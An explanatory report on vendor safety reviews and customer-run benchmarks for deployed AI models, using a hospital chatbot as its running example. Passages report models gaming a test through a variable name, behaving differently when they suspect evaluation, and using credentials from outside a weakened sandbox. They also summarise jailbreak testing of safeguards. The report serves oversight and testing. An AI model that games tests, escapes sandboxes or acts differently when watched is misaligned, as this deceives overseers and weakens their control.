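# Vendor Safety Reviews and Customer-Run Benchmarks for Deployed AI Models

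## Who tests an AI model before and after it is sold

Companies that develop large AI models test them for dangerous or unwanted behaviour before release and publish some of the results. Organisations that buy access can also test the models, using their own prompts, data and rules. Both kinds of testing involve sending inputs to a model and scoring the outputs, but different people run them and they cover different things. A buyer who mistakes one for the other can end up relying on a service that nobody has tested for the job it does.

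### One purchase and the parties behind it

A hospital might want a chat assistant on its website to answer patients' questions about appointments, medicines and preparing for surgery. It would probably sign a contract with a software firm, the integrator, which builds the assistant on a language model that it rents from a cloud company. The cloud company offers the model under an agreement with the model's developer. The hospital would rarely train a model itself or deal with the developer.

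| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (trains the model) | Training data, the model's internals, its own test results | The model itself and the baseline instructions that come with it |
| Cloud host (runs the model on its servers) | Requests and responses on their way through, volume of use | Serving software, default content filters, which versions are on offer |
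| Integrator (builds the assistant) | Its own code and prompts, the model's outputs | The assistant's instructions, documents, tools and filters, and the choice of model |
| Hospital (the customer) | Its own policies, complaints, whatever logs the contract provides | Which documents and uses it approves, and whether the service stays on |
| Patient (the end user) | The conversation | The question |

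Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, follow a customer-service chatbot through much the same sequence. They write that each party can generally see and control only the parts it manages. Instructions, for example, come in layers, as *Position is Power* (2025) explains. The developer's baseline instructions take precedence over those of the firm that builds the application, and both can override what the user types. The integrator might tell the assistant never to recommend a dose, but the hospital mostly cannot see whether something in the developer's layer conflicts with that rule.

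A developer learns less about real use when another company hosts its model. The host receives and processes the usage data, according to *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024), although users and application developers often expect privacy from it. When Microsoft hosts another publisher's model, it may give that publisher the customer's contact details and transaction details such as usage volume. From such records, a developer could learn that the hospital is a customer and how much traffic it generates, but not what patients ask. A company that fills several roles sees far more. OpenAI, for example, is the developer, host and application provider for ChatGPT.

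The chain can also be longer. In November 2026 Baseten, which runs open models for other businesses, announced that customers could use models such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 on its systems through Microsoft's catalogue, and pay through their existing Microsoft agreement. Baseten promises not to store prompts or responses. That suits a hospital's privacy officer, but if a model gives a bad answer, there may be no record to examine unless the integrator or the hospital keeps its own logs.

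*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that no single actor has a complete picture, so a regulator who puts the whole burden on one party makes it liable for things it can neither know nor control. The EU's AI Act splits the burden by role. Under the definitions in *Article 3*, a "provider" develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. The hospital is therefore a deployer, although researchers often use that word for the integrator. If the hospital built the assistant itself and launched it under its own name, it would also be a provider.

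### The kinds of testing

In an internal review, a model's developer or seller tests the model itself and decides whether to release it. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, plus more than 450 reviews of "sensitive uses", a category that includes systems for prioritising access to health care. Nearly 30% of the sensitive cases were custom solutions for particular customers, and nearly 21% of those, or about 28 projects, were in health care and life sciences. A hospital that commissions a custom system from Microsoft may therefore get a review of its own use, but one that buys through an integrator has no reason to assume it will. The figures do not include how many releases Microsoft changed or stopped as a result of its reviews.

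Vendors publish part of this work in a system card, a document reporting a released model's tests, results and safeguards. (Microsoft and others also use "model card" for similar documents.) Safeguards are measures that limit harmful behaviour, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring use. Microsoft tested its image generator MAI-Image-1 first without external filters, when it could produce a limited set of harmful images, and then with them.

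A buyer needs to know which of these two conditions a published result describes, because the buyer may not be running the same filters. In the Microsoft catalogue, language models on the pay-per-use service come with default filters for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content. Customers can switch these filters off, according to Microsoft's catalogue overview. The filters also do not operate if the customer's software reaches the model through an interface other than Microsoft's Model Inference API, unless the customer sets up filtering separately. An integrator could lose the protection through a routine engineering choice, without anyone at the hospital noticing.

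A customer-run benchmark is a fixed set of test cases and scoring rules that a buyer chooses and runs on a model it uses or may buy. A hospital, for example, could collect 300 questions from its phone lines, have its pharmacists and nurses write down what an acceptable answer must contain, and put the same questions to each product on its shortlist. Keeping the set fixed lets the hospital compare two products, or the same product before and after an update.

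Third-party evaluation is testing by a body that is neither the vendor nor the customer, such as a government institute or a specialist firm. Microsoft reports that over the past year it worked with ten firms on general AI risk and red teaming (deliberate attacks on a system to find its faults), and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It also has agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. All of this work is done with the vendor, and its subjects are very different from everyday questions such as a patient asking whether to skip a tablet.

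### Model and system, capability and safety

Much of the confusion about test results comes from uncertainty over whether a model or a system was tested. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that the boundary between the two is often ambiguous. They propose definitions simple enough for buyers to use. A model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. In the hospital's case, the rented language model is the model, and the instructions, the store of hospital leaflets, the filters and the chat window make it a system.

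The distinction between a model and the application built on it can determine who is responsible for a failure. Sun and colleagues cite the AlienChat case in China, in which a court convicted the developers of a chat application of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, rather than the underlying model's developer, because it found that components of the application had led the model to produce the material.

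Neumann and Singh give a hypothetical case that shows how an application can fail without any part breaking. An employee writes to a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the person's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A separate AI service reads the combined text and classifies it as a crisis. A language model then writes a reply suited to a crisis, and a passing complaint ends up as a formal report. Tests of the language model alone would not reveal this fault, because the model did its own task correctly. A test of the whole application could reveal it but would not necessarily show which component to fix. Because the case is hypothetical, it does not show how common such failures are.

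Published testing of finished systems seems to be scarce. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used AI agents, meaning products that carry out tasks with some autonomy. Nearly all of them run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, but only four of the 30 came with safety evaluations specific to the agent. The developers of some of the other 26 may well have run tests without publishing them. Either way, the documentation available to buyers mostly covers the underlying model rather than the agent they are buying.

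A capability test measures what a model can do, such as how many medical exam questions it answers correctly. A safety test checks whether the model breaks a rule or whether its safeguards withstand attacks. A model can score very well on the medical exam and still tell an anxious patient to stop taking a prescribed drug. The two types overlap in tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model knows enough to help make a weapon, where a high score is a bad result. Vendors often report both types side by side, so a buyer has to check whether a high or low score is better on each test.

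### Three properties that buyers call "safe"

When a vendor's salesperson tells a hospital that a model is safe, the salesperson could mean any of three properties, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

One thing to test is whether the model helps with catastrophic misuse, such as building a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. This is close to "systemic risk" in the AI Act, which ties the term to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and to harms that can spread at scale along the value chain. The developer and government institutes are best placed to run these tests, because they require a version of the model without its safeguards and people who know what real help with a weapon would look like. A hospital that buys the model has neither.

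Another test is whether the model behaves as its developer intends, which means following instructions in the right order of priority, declining what the developer's rules forbid, and accurately reporting what it has done. The developer again has the advantage, because it knows what it intended and can inspect the model and its training, while customers work from the outside. When Microsoft (2026) announced an AI Transparency Initiative in November, it conceded that organisations often cannot reconstruct what happened between a request and an outcome, and that existing controls cannot show what happens inside models or independently verify models' accounts of their own behaviour. Microsoft was promoting its own remedy, but the admission also covers its own products. Outside evaluators matter most for this test because the developer also has a product to sell.

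A model can behave as its developer intended and still be wrong for the customer. For example, a model designed to discuss medicines freely with adults may answer questions about doses, even though the hospital using it wants all such questions to go to a pharmacist.

The hospital mostly cares that the service does not fail in its own use, with its patients, leaflets and settings. The hospital is best placed to test this, usually with the integrator's help, because it decides what counts as a failure and has the real questions. Government testing is not a substitute, because the UK institute does not assess what a model will do in a specific organisation or industry, as the business publication Raconteur points out in advice to buyers. The institute's work is more like setting safety standards for power tools, which will not stop someone from drilling into a live cable.

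Raconteur's conclusion that deployers are liable for anything that goes wrong in deployment is too sweeping. A hospital can test for wrong answers about its own procedures, but it cannot inspect the cause of a failure if the host replaces the model overnight or the developer has missed a serious flaw. Deployers should run the tests they are best placed to run, but that does not by itself settle who should be liable for a failure.

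An assistant can have some of these properties without the others. It could refuse every request about weapons, follow its instructions exactly, and still give a patient the wrong advice about blood thinners before an operation because someone left an outdated leaflet in the document store. Another assistant could answer all 300 of the hospital's questions correctly but be easily persuaded to explain how to make a toxin.

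### Microsoft's division of the work

Microsoft documents a version of this division for Foundry, the catalogue of more than 1,900 models on its Azure cloud platform. In the current transparency note for Foundry's safety-testing tools, Microsoft says it has evaluated the models "sold directly by Azure" against its own Responsible AI standards. It has not evaluated the others, which include Anthropic's models and open models from the Hugging Face hub and Fireworks AI. For both groups, Microsoft says, "Customers should conduct their own risk and safety evaluations."

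An earlier version, Microsoft's *Transparency Note for Azure AI Studio safety evaluations*, contains neither the statement about which models Microsoft has evaluated nor the instruction to customers, so Microsoft has since made the split explicit. The new sentences are useful to buyers, but they also protect Microsoft, since a customer who has read them will find it harder to argue that it relied on Microsoft's review.

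Microsoft has not evaluated the vast majority of the models in its catalogue, but their providers may have tested them. Anthropic, for example, tests its models and publishes the results. The catalogue pages describe partner and community models as "typically validated by providers themselves". That may mean months of work for a model from a large laboratory, but the word "typically" implies that the provider of a small community model may not have validated it at all.

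It is not always obvious whether Microsoft treats a model as its own or a partner's. Microsoft bills the models it sells directly as first-party services and bills partner models through a separate marketplace. It bills the Baseten models as first-party consumption, although Baseten runs them and other companies developed them. Baseten's announcement does not mention a safety evaluation by Microsoft, so the hospital's integrator would have to ask whether there was one.

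Microsoft's testing tool does not replace the customer's own testing. It uses a fine-tuned GPT-4o to attack the customer's application and a second GPT-4o to label the responses. It reports a "defect rate", the percentage of test cases whose severity passes a threshold. The tool covers hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content, copyrighted material, and attempts to trick the application into ignoring its rules, but not errors such as a wrong dose.

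Microsoft also acknowledges that the tool works best in English and that its tests for hateful content do not cover disability, sexuality or religion. The company compared the automatic labels with human ones on single messages, not whole conversations. Agreement was high for sexual and self-harm content and lower for violence and hate. Microsoft advises customers to have domain experts review the results, and warns that the tool does not replace manual attacks designed around the customer's own field and users.

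A buyer on this platform may therefore have a vendor's review of the model, a generic scan of the application, and perhaps a benchmark of its own. Two questions are partly empirical: how much the hospital can learn about its assistant from the vendor's review, and how much it can learn about the underlying model from its own 300 questions. The answers determine how a buyer should use both kinds of evidence when it chooses a service, negotiates the contract and monitors the service afterwards.

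## What vendors check before release and what they publish

What the hospital can learn from a vendor's review depends on what the vendor tests and how much of that it publishes. The largest developers follow a company safety framework, which is a published policy that lists the severe risks the company tracks, the capability levels that call for stronger protection, and the people who decide. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes at length how OpenAI applied it to the model it released on 3 September.

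### Risk categories and thresholds

OpenAI tracks three kinds of severe risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning models that can do AI research. A model can reach a High or a Critical level in each. In biology, a model is High if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, and Critical if it could help an expert develop a dangerous new one. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

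OpenAI rated Astra High in biology and chemistry, Critical in cybersecurity (its first model at that level), and below High in self-improvement. None of these categories covers everyday health advice, which OpenAI tests separately. The framework has no threshold for it.

### Tests without safeguards

A model that refuses dangerous questions can score low on a safety test even if it could answer them. To account for this, OpenAI either counts refusals as correct answers, which gives a cautious upper estimate of the model's knowledge, or tests a "helpful-only" version without the usual training to refuse. For the High level in biology, it used four tests of laboratory troubleshooting and set each threshold from the scores of human experts.

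| Test (number of questions) | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images (322) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols (108) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice (60) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols (156) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed the threshold on three of the four tests, but on the hands-on test it did so only after the adjustment, which raised its score by 16 out of 60 questions. A reader who saw only the raw score would wrongly conclude that the model had not passed the threshold on that test.

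OpenAI found it harder to set thresholds for the Critical level. Astra scored below all four thresholds, but OpenAI based them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and expects to change them. OpenAI also found a flaw in an older test that asked the model to pick out the proteins that bind to a target. Some trial versions had worked out from a variable name containing "single_true" that each question had only one right answer. OpenAI found this by reading the transcripts, which outsiders do not have.

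For cybersecurity, OpenAI also had Astra attack real software in a laboratory, where experts supervised for safety but could not give hints. Astra broke into a web browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra needed 12 more hours to break into the official version. Irregular, an outside security firm, reported that Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not successfully attack any of the fully hardened targets. The evidence was mixed, and OpenAI chose the more cautious rating.

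Anthropic's reviews also depend on judgement. When it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, it had experts attempt difficult projects with the model's help. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results from Anthropic's card. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided the model had not reached its second biology threshold. The blogger agrees, but points out that readers cannot tell what higher number would have changed the decision.

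Thezvi thinks Anthropic got a different threshold wrong, the one for models that speed up AI research. Days earlier, the research group METR had estimated that AI was making AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times faster. The objection is somewhat weaker because METR had tested an early version of the model that was stronger at research than the released one.

Cheaper models often get a shorter review. OpenAI skipped the Critical biology tests for GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every High test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 likewise starts from the finding that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. This is reasonable for weapons risk, since a weaker model should be less dangerous, but a weaker model does not necessarily give patients safer answers.

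### Tests with safeguards, and attacks on them

OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests, filters content, and suspends accounts that repeatedly try to get around these safeguards. It tests some of these protections individually.

One test of the model alone uses a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber jailbreaks and 98.2% of the most severe biological ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0% and 10.3%. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI generated the prompts by attacking its earlier models. To check that Astra had not just learned the style of one attacker, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an automated attacker that it had not used in training. Astra's results do not carry over to Luna, the cheaper model, which refused 73.0% of the severe biological prompts.

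The research nonprofit SecureBio tested a version of Astra with safeguards in place, using its own set of requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, compared with 66.2% and 99% for its predecessor. A hospital would notice the increase in refusals of harmless requests before the increase in refusals of harmful ones, because nurses and pharmacists ask many legitimate questions about dangerous substances.

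The company then attacks its own safeguards. OpenAI's testers could read the model's reasoning and the internal rules its filters apply, which ordinary attackers cannot. One part of the automated testing used about 200,000 GPU-hours. Old cyber jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits, but the testing found new ones that got the model to help with exploit development. OpenAI added protections against these and kept testing.

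Four private firms also looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria, which required a jailbreak to unlock forbidden help while leaving the model capable enough to use it. Anthropic reported a similar result for Claude Fable 5 in June. More than 1,000 hours of testing did not produce a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of forbidden request, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Neither result rules out jailbreaks that work on fewer kinds of request.

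### The decision and its conditions

OpenAI's staff put the evidence about safeguards into an internal report. The company's Safety Advisory Group uses the report to make a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership, which is also responsible for the company's revenue, then decides whether the safeguards are good enough for release. The public card contains only a summary of the report.

Vendors can restrict what users can do with a model when they release it. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI announced that only a group of testers would at first be able to use it for advanced security work, and that a wider programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue, would follow. In September, Anthropic released one model under two names. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has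 fewer of these safeguards.

Anthropic sends requests that Fable 5.2 blocks to older models, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said that under 5% of sessions set off the safeguards, and it told users when this happened. A hospital that tests Fable on questions about infections may therefore be scoring a different model on some of them.

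With Astra, OpenAI introduced a system that monitors the model for signs that it is acting outside its instructions and can pause a conversation. The system covers Astra in Codex (OpenAI's coding tool), ChatGPT and the Responses API, but not in Chat Completions, the other interface through which developers reach the model. Some kinds of request through the Responses API can raise an alert but cannot trigger a pause. As with Microsoft's filters, coverage therefore depends on which interface the integrator chooses. A customer whose contract forbids OpenAI to keep its data may get no detailed explanation when the system stops a conversation.

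### The system card and its corrections

The developer publishes the system card after the decision. These documents now change after publication. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a public test of health answers, because it had set up the test wrongly. The corrected figure is 58.3 out of 100, against 54.5 for Luna. A hospital that copied the score into a purchasing file in the first two weeks would have had the wrong number for the test closest to its own use.

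Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June and listed several corrections two days later, including to figures labelled with the wrong model's name. According to one entry, the first edition had described an initial version of the safeguards on "frontier LLM development", the building of advanced language models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a commentary on the launch, had criticised Anthropic for putting this safeguard deep in the card, while the filters for cybersecurity and biology notify users when they act. Customers who read only the announcement could have missed it. It would make sense for buyers to keep a dated copy of the card and check the list of changes before renewing a contract.

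### Work that only the vendor can do

Customers lack access to the training data as well as the helpful-only model, which affects how far they can trust a score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test in which a model turns known browser flaws into attacks. OpenAI suspected that the training data included some of the flaws, because in one task Astra failed with the flaw it was given and then succeeded by recalling another. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws that became known after the model's training data ended.

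A vendor can also test a new model on records of real use. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff with Astra in place of the original model, and counted how often Astra did something the user had not wanted. Astra produced about 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that the result applies more to its own staff than to customers, who use the model differently.

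The same exercise measured evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Astra's written reasoning showed it in 8.83% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of a test, more often than any other recent Claude model, and Help Net Security reports that the company concedes this makes real behaviour harder to predict. In more than 1,800 scenarios built to tempt the model out of a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment), Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1%, down from 21% for Mythos 5.1. Better training probably explains much of the fall, but a model may also behave better when it suspects a test.

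A vendor can delay or restrict a model for everyone, while a customer can only decline to buy it. While developing Astra, OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet its new security rules and required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it.

### What release reports leave out

OpenAI's card is unusually full, and one company's document is little evidence about the industry. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders. It covered seven topics and left out subjects such as biological weapons. It scored each report on each topic from 0 to 3, with 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for results with too little detail on method, and 3 for enough detail to interpret the results.

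Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. The gap probably exaggerates how much more thorough the outsiders were. The researchers found the outside papers by searching for each topic, so a paper on bias was in the sample because it measured bias, whereas a release report scored zero for every topic it skipped. The release reports of four large developers also differ a good deal from one another:

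| Topic (scores from 0 to 3) | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 1.22 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.47 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.29 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Environmental costs | 0.00 | 1.13 | 2.75 | 0.29 |
| Privacy and data protection | 0.11 | 1.27 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Financial costs | 0.22 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
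| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

A hospital would care most about unequal performance and privacy, because its patients speak many languages and may type in their diagnoses. Three of the four developers scored 0.5 or less on privacy.

Reuel and colleagues also found that reporting has declined, most clearly on environmental costs, where the average fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. They describe a similar fall for bias, and Meta went from detailed results for its early Llama models to vague mentions in its latest release. But the quarterly average for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09 between the second and third quarters of 2025. Each quarter has only 11 to 22 models, so the average depends a lot on which companies released models.

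The researchers also interviewed ten people from companies and nonprofits that develop models about why the gaps exist. The practical reasons were too few staff and no good tests for several topics. Other reasons were about image. One interviewee from a company said that bias was something "we downplay" in the current political climate, and another said that firms keep quiet about the environment to avoid looking bad. Harmful content gets attention because it can embarrass the companies that buy the model. An interviewee also said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

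If that is typical, customers have more influence than they may think, since a hospital group that asks for privacy results before it signs a contract gives the developer one of those reasons. But ten interviews, mostly with people in Europe and North America, are thin evidence for the whole industry. The scores also measure whether developers reported a test and in how much detail, not how good the test was.

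### What the frameworks commit companies to

The company frameworks cover the severe risks that Reuel and colleagues left out. For the organisation SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the twelve frameworks that existed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices from the twelve frameworks would have scored 54%.

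Companies scored lowest in some of the areas an outsider would most want to check. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it is willing to accept. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who could veto a release. Several measure their risk against their competitors' risk, so standards could slip across the industry without any company breaking its own policy.

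Stelling and colleagues graded documents, so an 18% score doesn't measure what a company actually does, which may be more or less than it has promised. They accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical and restrictions followed, which shows that a company can act on its thresholds. But an outsider could not have predicted from the policy exactly what OpenAI would do, and that is the assessors' main complaint.

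The wording of a vendor's safety framework now has legal weight. Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires a framework. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. These fines may also give companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

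### The case for publishing results with and without safeguards

In early 2025, researchers at the safety organisation FAR.AI argued that developers should publish both pre-mitigation results (without safeguards) and post-mitigation results (with them). Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, reason that each result is ambiguous without the other. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still be dangerous if someone breaks the safeguards or steals the model. A model that agrees to help may be harmless if it does not know enough. Taken together, the results suggest different actions:

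| | Model refuses dangerous requests | Model helps with them |
|---|---|---|
| **Lacks dangerous capability** | Probably safe to release, even for download | May be safe now, but safeguards need work before the next model |
| **Has dangerous capability** | Offer only through a controlled service, and protect the model from theft | Strengthen safeguards before any release |

They tested this on four models of the time. They could not get versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models almost never refused. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests, kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied. On the knowledge questions, GPT-4o and o1 scored 70% to 75%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with 50% of the unsafe requests,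 and the other three models with 10% to 15%. OpenAI's two models therefore had about the same level of knowledge, but GPT-4o complied much more often.

Fifty per cent of 39 questions is about 20, so the exact rates are uncertain, though the gap between GPT-4o and the others is large. If the limit on the knowledge test is set at 60%, GPT-4o needs better safeguards before any release, but if it is set at 80%, the model is acceptable for now. Bowen and colleagues present their numbers as an illustration, not a safety verdict.

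One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, so if the model lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, its refusals do not matter. The researchers answer that the next model may have that knowledge, and the company should find out beforehand whether its safeguards work. Another objection is that a version made without safeguards would be worth stealing. The researchers accept this and recommend strict security. They also concede that their proposal addresses misuse by people and does little about models that pursue their own aims.

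One industry review found that only OpenAI, in its system card for o1, had compared results with and without safeguards in any detail. Anthropic reported results for a "low-refusal" version, Google reported results for the version with safeguards, and Meta gave a single vague sentence about weapons risk. DeepSeek reported no safety tests of its model.

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish much more. Astra's card includes raw scores, scores adjusted for refusals, helpful-only scores and jailbreak results. It also compares safeguard levels on the same tasks. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept attack on a known flaw under the standard safeguards, and 92% under the looser rules for vetted defenders. Anthropic's two-name releases allow a similar comparison. Business Standard's *Claude Fable 5 explained* reports high success rates for Mythos 5 on offensive hacking tests and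 almost none for Fable 5 with its safeguards active.

In biology, Astra's card still takes its results with and without safeguards from different tests, so a reader cannot subtract one from the other to measure the safeguards' effect. OpenAI also tested difficult everyday conversations without the outer layer of safeguards, but tested its rules for teenagers with the protections on. For a hospital whose cloud host does not run OpenAI's outer layer, the results for the model alone may be the better guide.

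### Reasons for withholding detail

Security is the strongest reason for withholding details, but it is usually temporary. OpenAI did not name the browser and operating system that Astra broke into, because their makers may not yet have fixed the flaws. Most of the reason for secrecy disappears once the fixes are released.

OpenAI also withholds its scenarios of how someone might make a biological weapon, along with parts of its safeguards report that could help an attacker. This material could stay dangerous for years. But OpenAI showed the weapons scenarios to selected outside experts, so the danger is a reason to limit who sees such material rather than to withhold it from everyone. Bowen and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which companies would give full methods and results to government institutes, and the public would learn at least whether a model had crossed each threshold.

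Trade secrets are harder to judge from outside. A rival could learn something from how much computing power a model used, or from how a company filters its training data. Companies may also fear lawsuits. Reuel and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that developers avoid documenting their data because they may have used some of it unlawfully. Documenting it could harm the company, but customers don't need to accept that as a reason for leaving it undocumented.

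These reasons don't justify withholding failure rates. OpenAI published Astra's refusal rates for five kinds of jailbreak, with margins of error, but not the prompts, so a company can report how often its safeguards fail without showing anyone how to defeat them. Microsoft's 2026 report left out how many releases the company had changed or stopped because of its own reviews, a figure that wouldn't help an attacker either.

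## How a customer builds a safety benchmark and reads its results

A vendor's published results cannot show how often an assistant breaks a rule that one hospital made for itself, so the hospital has to measure that with its own cases. Several government bodies now publish instructions for such testing. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, covers finished applications built on large language models (LLMs). It draws on a pilot in which 17 organisations that use generative AI worked with 16 specialist testing firms (AI Verify Foundation, *Global AI Assurance Pilot*, 2025). In the United States, the standards agency NIST wrote its draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, mainly for technical staff but also invites comments from procurement specialists.

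### Choosing the harms and collecting the cases

IMDA suggests starting with what people will use the application for, then checking which of five common risks apply: wrong or invented answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and prompts written to override the application's rules. In its example of a medical chatbot for internal use, wrong answers and bias matter most, while leaks and hostile prompts matter less because outsiders cannot reach the chatbot. But anyone can use the assistant on the hospital's website, so the hospital has to test for leaks and hostile prompts too. Wrong answers about medicines are still the most serious risk because they could injure a patient.

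The hospital then needs rules that a grader can apply. "Give safe advice about medicines" is too vague. A better rule is that the assistant must never state a dose or tell a patient to start, stop or skip a medicine, and must pass such questions to a pharmacist. Two pharmacists who read the same answer should nearly always agree on whether it breaks this rule. An answer fails if it breaks the rule or contradicts the hospital's leaflet on preparing for surgery.

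The hospital can sample real questions or write new ones. The failure rate on a random sample from its phone lines, with personal details removed, estimates the failure rate in use, as long as people type roughly what they would have asked on the phone. Written cases can cover events too rare to turn up in a sample, such as a patient who mentions an overdose in passing. They test how the assistant handles emergencies, but they don't measure how often patients will get a bad answer. The hospital samples 300 questions, 200 about medicines and 100 about surgery, and keeps 40 written emergencies as a separate set, because a combined failure rate would be hard to interpret.

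These sizes fit IMDA's rule of thumb of 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. IMDA also recommends involving subject experts and varying the wording of prompts, including with misspellings. Software can generate questions and expected answers from an application's own documents with little effort, but questions generated from a leaflet cover only what the leaflet answers. Patients also ask about things the leaflet leaves out, and the assistant should then admit that it cannot help rather than invent an answer.

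An assistant that refuses every question would pass all of these tests, so the hospital also needs harmless questions that look risky. IMDA points to a public test called XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts. The hospital could write 100 safe prompts of its own, such as how to kill head lice or whether it is normal to feel drugged after an anaesthetic, and count how many the assistant refuses.

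### Fixing the setup and repeating the run

The answers depend on the test setup as well as the model. Before the run, the hospital should record the exact model version, the date, the assistant's instructions, the edition of the leaflets, the filters, the settings and the number of attempts per question. It should also send the questions through the same interface that patients will use, since some filters work only on certain interfaces.

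When the hospital compares two products, it should grade both in exactly the same way, but it can give them different instructions, because a prompt that suits one model may work badly on another. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments' AI testing bodies, distinguishes consistent grading from consistent instructions. If the hospital is buying a finished assistant, each integrator should use its own best instructions, because that is what the hospital would get.

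Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer on one attempt and an unsafe one on the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a single attempt can miss. The researchers put 313 openly harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models. They recorded each model's most likely answer, then sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

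| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

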